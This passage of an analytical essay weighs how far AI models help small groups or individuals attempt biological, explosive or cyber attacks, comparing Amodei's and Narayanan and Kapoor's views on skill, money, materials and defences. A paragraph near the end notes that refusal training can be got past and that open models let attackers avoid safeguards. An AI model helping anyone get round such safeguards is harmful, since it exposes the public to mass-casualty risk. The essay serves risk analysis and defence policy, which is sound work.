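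Amodei would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. He is concerned about the total risk across millions of people over a few years, because an attack could cause millions of casualties. The evidence on patience suggests attempts would be rare, which lowers that risk but does not remove it.

### Manual skill, materials and the people who gain first

According to Amodei, sceptics said in 2023 that models added nothing to what people could find on Google, then retreated to saying that models could help with theory but not with a whole project. He says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed substantial uplift in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success. He thinks models are approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree in another field through the whole process.

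Saying that AI gives uplift in several areas is a weaker claim than saying it gives uplift across a whole project, and Active Site's trial found no clear gain across its core tasks. Better models may correct some of the bad advice that held back the beginners in that trial, so sceptics who relied on its result would probably have to weaken their claims again. But Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that a novice still has to learn the practical work does not depend on how good the advice is.

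There is also evidence that practical skill in violence still passes from person to person. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Later press reports alleged that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to get drone training. The alleged training came after this growth, so it can't have caused it. But if the reports are accurate, well-funded organisations thought it worth sending people to a war to learn skills that manuals and models already describe.

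Controlled materials are a separate obstacle, because advice doesn't give anyone permission to buy them. Amodei agrees that controls would help but doubts that they work at present. He wrote in January 2026 that American federal law did not require gene synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that screening should have caught. If that is typical, what looks like a 5 per cent step on paper may be much easier in practice.

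Some people accept that models help but think beginners are the wrong people to watch. They expect models to help people with partial training for some time before the models are good enough to help beginners, so tests on beginners would give a late warning.

Suppose that a trained person has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of nine steps in the ten-step plan and a 5 per cent chance of completing the tenth, and that a model raises the chance at the tenth to 40 per cent. The chance that the whole plan succeeds rises from 0.67 to 5.4 per cent. If a model instead raises a novice's chance at every step from 30 to 40 per cent, the novice's chance of success rises from about 0.0006 to 0.01 per cent. The novice gains more in proportion, but it would take about 500 such novices to equal the danger from one such expert.

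Novices who want to do harm may well outnumber such experts by more than that, but nobody knows the ratio. There is little public evidence on how much experts gain from AI. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's expert trials, people scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but that Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no reported margins of error, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

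The risks of AI helping trained people and of it helping beginners call for somewhat different precautions. A trained person with one gap in their knowledge may need to ask only a few questions, which look like any scientist's, while a beginner needs weeks of guidance, which an AI company has more chance of noticing.

### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people exaggerate what a more capable model can do by itself. According to a summary of the paper, it distinguishes intelligence from power. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do far more because they have inherited tools and knowledge. By the same reasoning, a model that gives a loner a virologist's knowledge does not give him a virologist's laboratory, colleagues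 or standing with suppliers.

Narayanan and Kapoor usually apply this reasoning to the economy, where they expect AI to spread slowly because companies must build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. This dispute matters less for small violent groups. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. A criminal does not need a training budget or a legal department's approval. Boko Haram, for example, adopted chatbots quickly.

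Their case about misuse therefore depends on physical obstacles and on defence. They say a biological attack still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. In computing, they point out that people have for years had automatic tools for finding software flaws, which are free to download and far exceed what anyone can do by hand. Defenders ended up benefiting from these tools, partly because they have better access to their own systems.

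Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the adjustment to the internet did not go smoothly, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices to be at real risk during the change to AI. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Those teenagers had almost no money, and weak defences made up for their lack of skill.

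Amodei is fairly close to them on computer crime, where he thinks defence might keep up and expects few deaths. He disagrees about biology because a contagious disease spreads by itself, while vaccination and treatment have to reach large numbers of people quickly. In his view, small actors matter most where destroying is much easier than defending, since an attacker then doesn't need to be powerful, and weak actors far outnumber strong ones.

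This disagreement about defence probably matters more than the one about how capable models will become, because a successful attack by a small group does much less harm if society can detect and contain an outbreak. Without that ability, even a 0.67 per cent chance may be too high.

### Whether money becomes the limit again

Suppose that a machine now does the aeroplane club's welding for almost nothing. The number of aeroplanes that a club with £M can finish is then

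N = M / 40,000.

When skill becomes easy to get, money becomes the limit for anything with expensive parts. A club with £80,000 but no welder could not build an aeroplane before. Now it can build two, and extra money, which was useless to it, would buy more. A club with £8,000 still cannot build one.

The parts for many attacks are inexpensive. The London bombers killed 52 people on a small budget, so if AI made other cells as competent as they were, a lack of money would more often limit the size of their attacks than prevent them.

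Materials for more destructive weapons can be hard to obtain at any price, and then access is the limit. A secret group with enough money can equip a laboratory, but it must also explain the laboratory to landlords and suppliers, and money only partly solves that problem. Aum had both money and land, and it still dismantled its facilities when it feared a raid.

The cost of premises may also fall. Anterola and colleagues quote a 2018 warning from the National Academies that automation could let people do dangerous work at a smaller scale, for "less cost" and with less prior knowledge. Joy's prediction would then be closer to coming true, since money and skill would both matter less. For now, though, automated laboratories are expensive.

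Attackers who use capable AI have a new expense, which is computing. On the prices assumed earlier, one attempt at AISI's simulated company network would cost between $200 and $2,000. That is little for a single intrusion, but an attacker who wants thousands of attempts must pay for each one. Someone who runs an open model to avoid an AI company's safeguards would also have to buy or rent powerful computers. Amodei imagines people renting the equivalent of expert staff by the task, and a richer group could rent more of them.

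Money also pays for second attempts. In the ten-step plan at 60 per cent, suppose that the group can afford to try each step twice and that the tries are independent. Its chance at each step becomes

1 − 0.4² = 0.84,

and the whole plan succeeds about 17 per cent of the time. On these invented numbers, paying for a second try at every step helps more than a model that raises each chance from 60 to 80 per cent. The result depends on the group being able to recognise its failures and change something between tries, which Aum's biologists could not. If AI gave a group that judgement, its money would begin to work for it.

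For this reason, AI that supplies skill cheaply may help wealthy, incompetent groups at least as much as poor ones. Other AI companies' safety thresholds are no more specific about money than Anthropic's. Among the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues reproduce, Google DeepMind's refers to "low to medium resourced actors", while OpenAI's lower threshold concerns novices and doesn't mention resources.

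AI could also make a small, poor group less dependent on a rich sponsor. A state or large movement normally takes decades to build up an armed group with training, equipment and funds, and Kempkey and colleagues think AI might shorten that time. They are less confident in this than in their other conclusions about terrorism because it has no precedent.

### Which protections then matter

**Access controls.** When an attacker's chances at each step of a plan multiply, halving the chance at any necessary step halves the chance that the whole plan succeeds. A defender can therefore guard the step that is cheapest to protect, or the one where controls bother the fewest lawful users. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of orders, tracking who can obtain dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work the same way whether the attacker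 learned from a model, a book or a university.

Access controls protect much less if there is an unguarded route around them. The anthrax letters show that they must also cover people who already have access. For attacks with knives, vehicles or an internet connection, such controls have little to guard.

**Model safeguards.** Anthropic trains its models to refuse requests for help with weapons. Amodei admits that people can get past this training in any model, so since mid-2025 Anthropic has also used classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous biological answers. They are meant to stop sustained, step-by-step advice more than single facts. He says they have held up well against determined attempts to get past them, though this is the company's own assessment. The classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. A competitor could save that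 money by leaving them out, which is one reason he wants laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that safeguards inside a model cannot be the main defence, because harm often depends on context that the model does not have. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is an advertisement or a fraud. This seems right for phishing but less convincing for months of guidance towards a biological weapon, where the purpose would be clear from the conversation. They also accept that safeguards hinder "casual threat actors", who are roughly the impulsive, unskilled people Amodei worries about most. Safeguards may therefore be most useful against the group that AI would otherwise help most.

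Models that anyone can download and change are a harder problem. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that these are only months behind the best commercial models. If so, safeguards on commercial models only delay the danger. They would use the delay to strengthen defences elsewhere. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, where controls were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is very hard to get, but AI has no such physical bottleneck.

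After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a warning against overreaction. The comparison is limited, because written instructions provide the explicit knowledge that the Glasgow bombers could already look up, while a model can also answer questions when the instructions fail.

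Banks already struggled to notice self-financed cells, and cheap AI would make this harder. A group that asks a chatbot for help does not have to pay a specialist, send a recruit to a camp or receive money from abroad, so the only payment left for a bank to notice is a small monthly charge that millions of other people also pay.

Where money becomes the limit again, though, the group has to make purchases that others may notice. An individual who buys laboratory equipment, or rents a great deal of computing power without an obvious reason, stands out more than someone paying for flying lessons did in 2000. Suppliers are better placed than banks to notice, because a bank sees only the amount and the payee, while a supplier knows what the customer ordered. A supplier can also refuse the order, as some American companies did with Aum.
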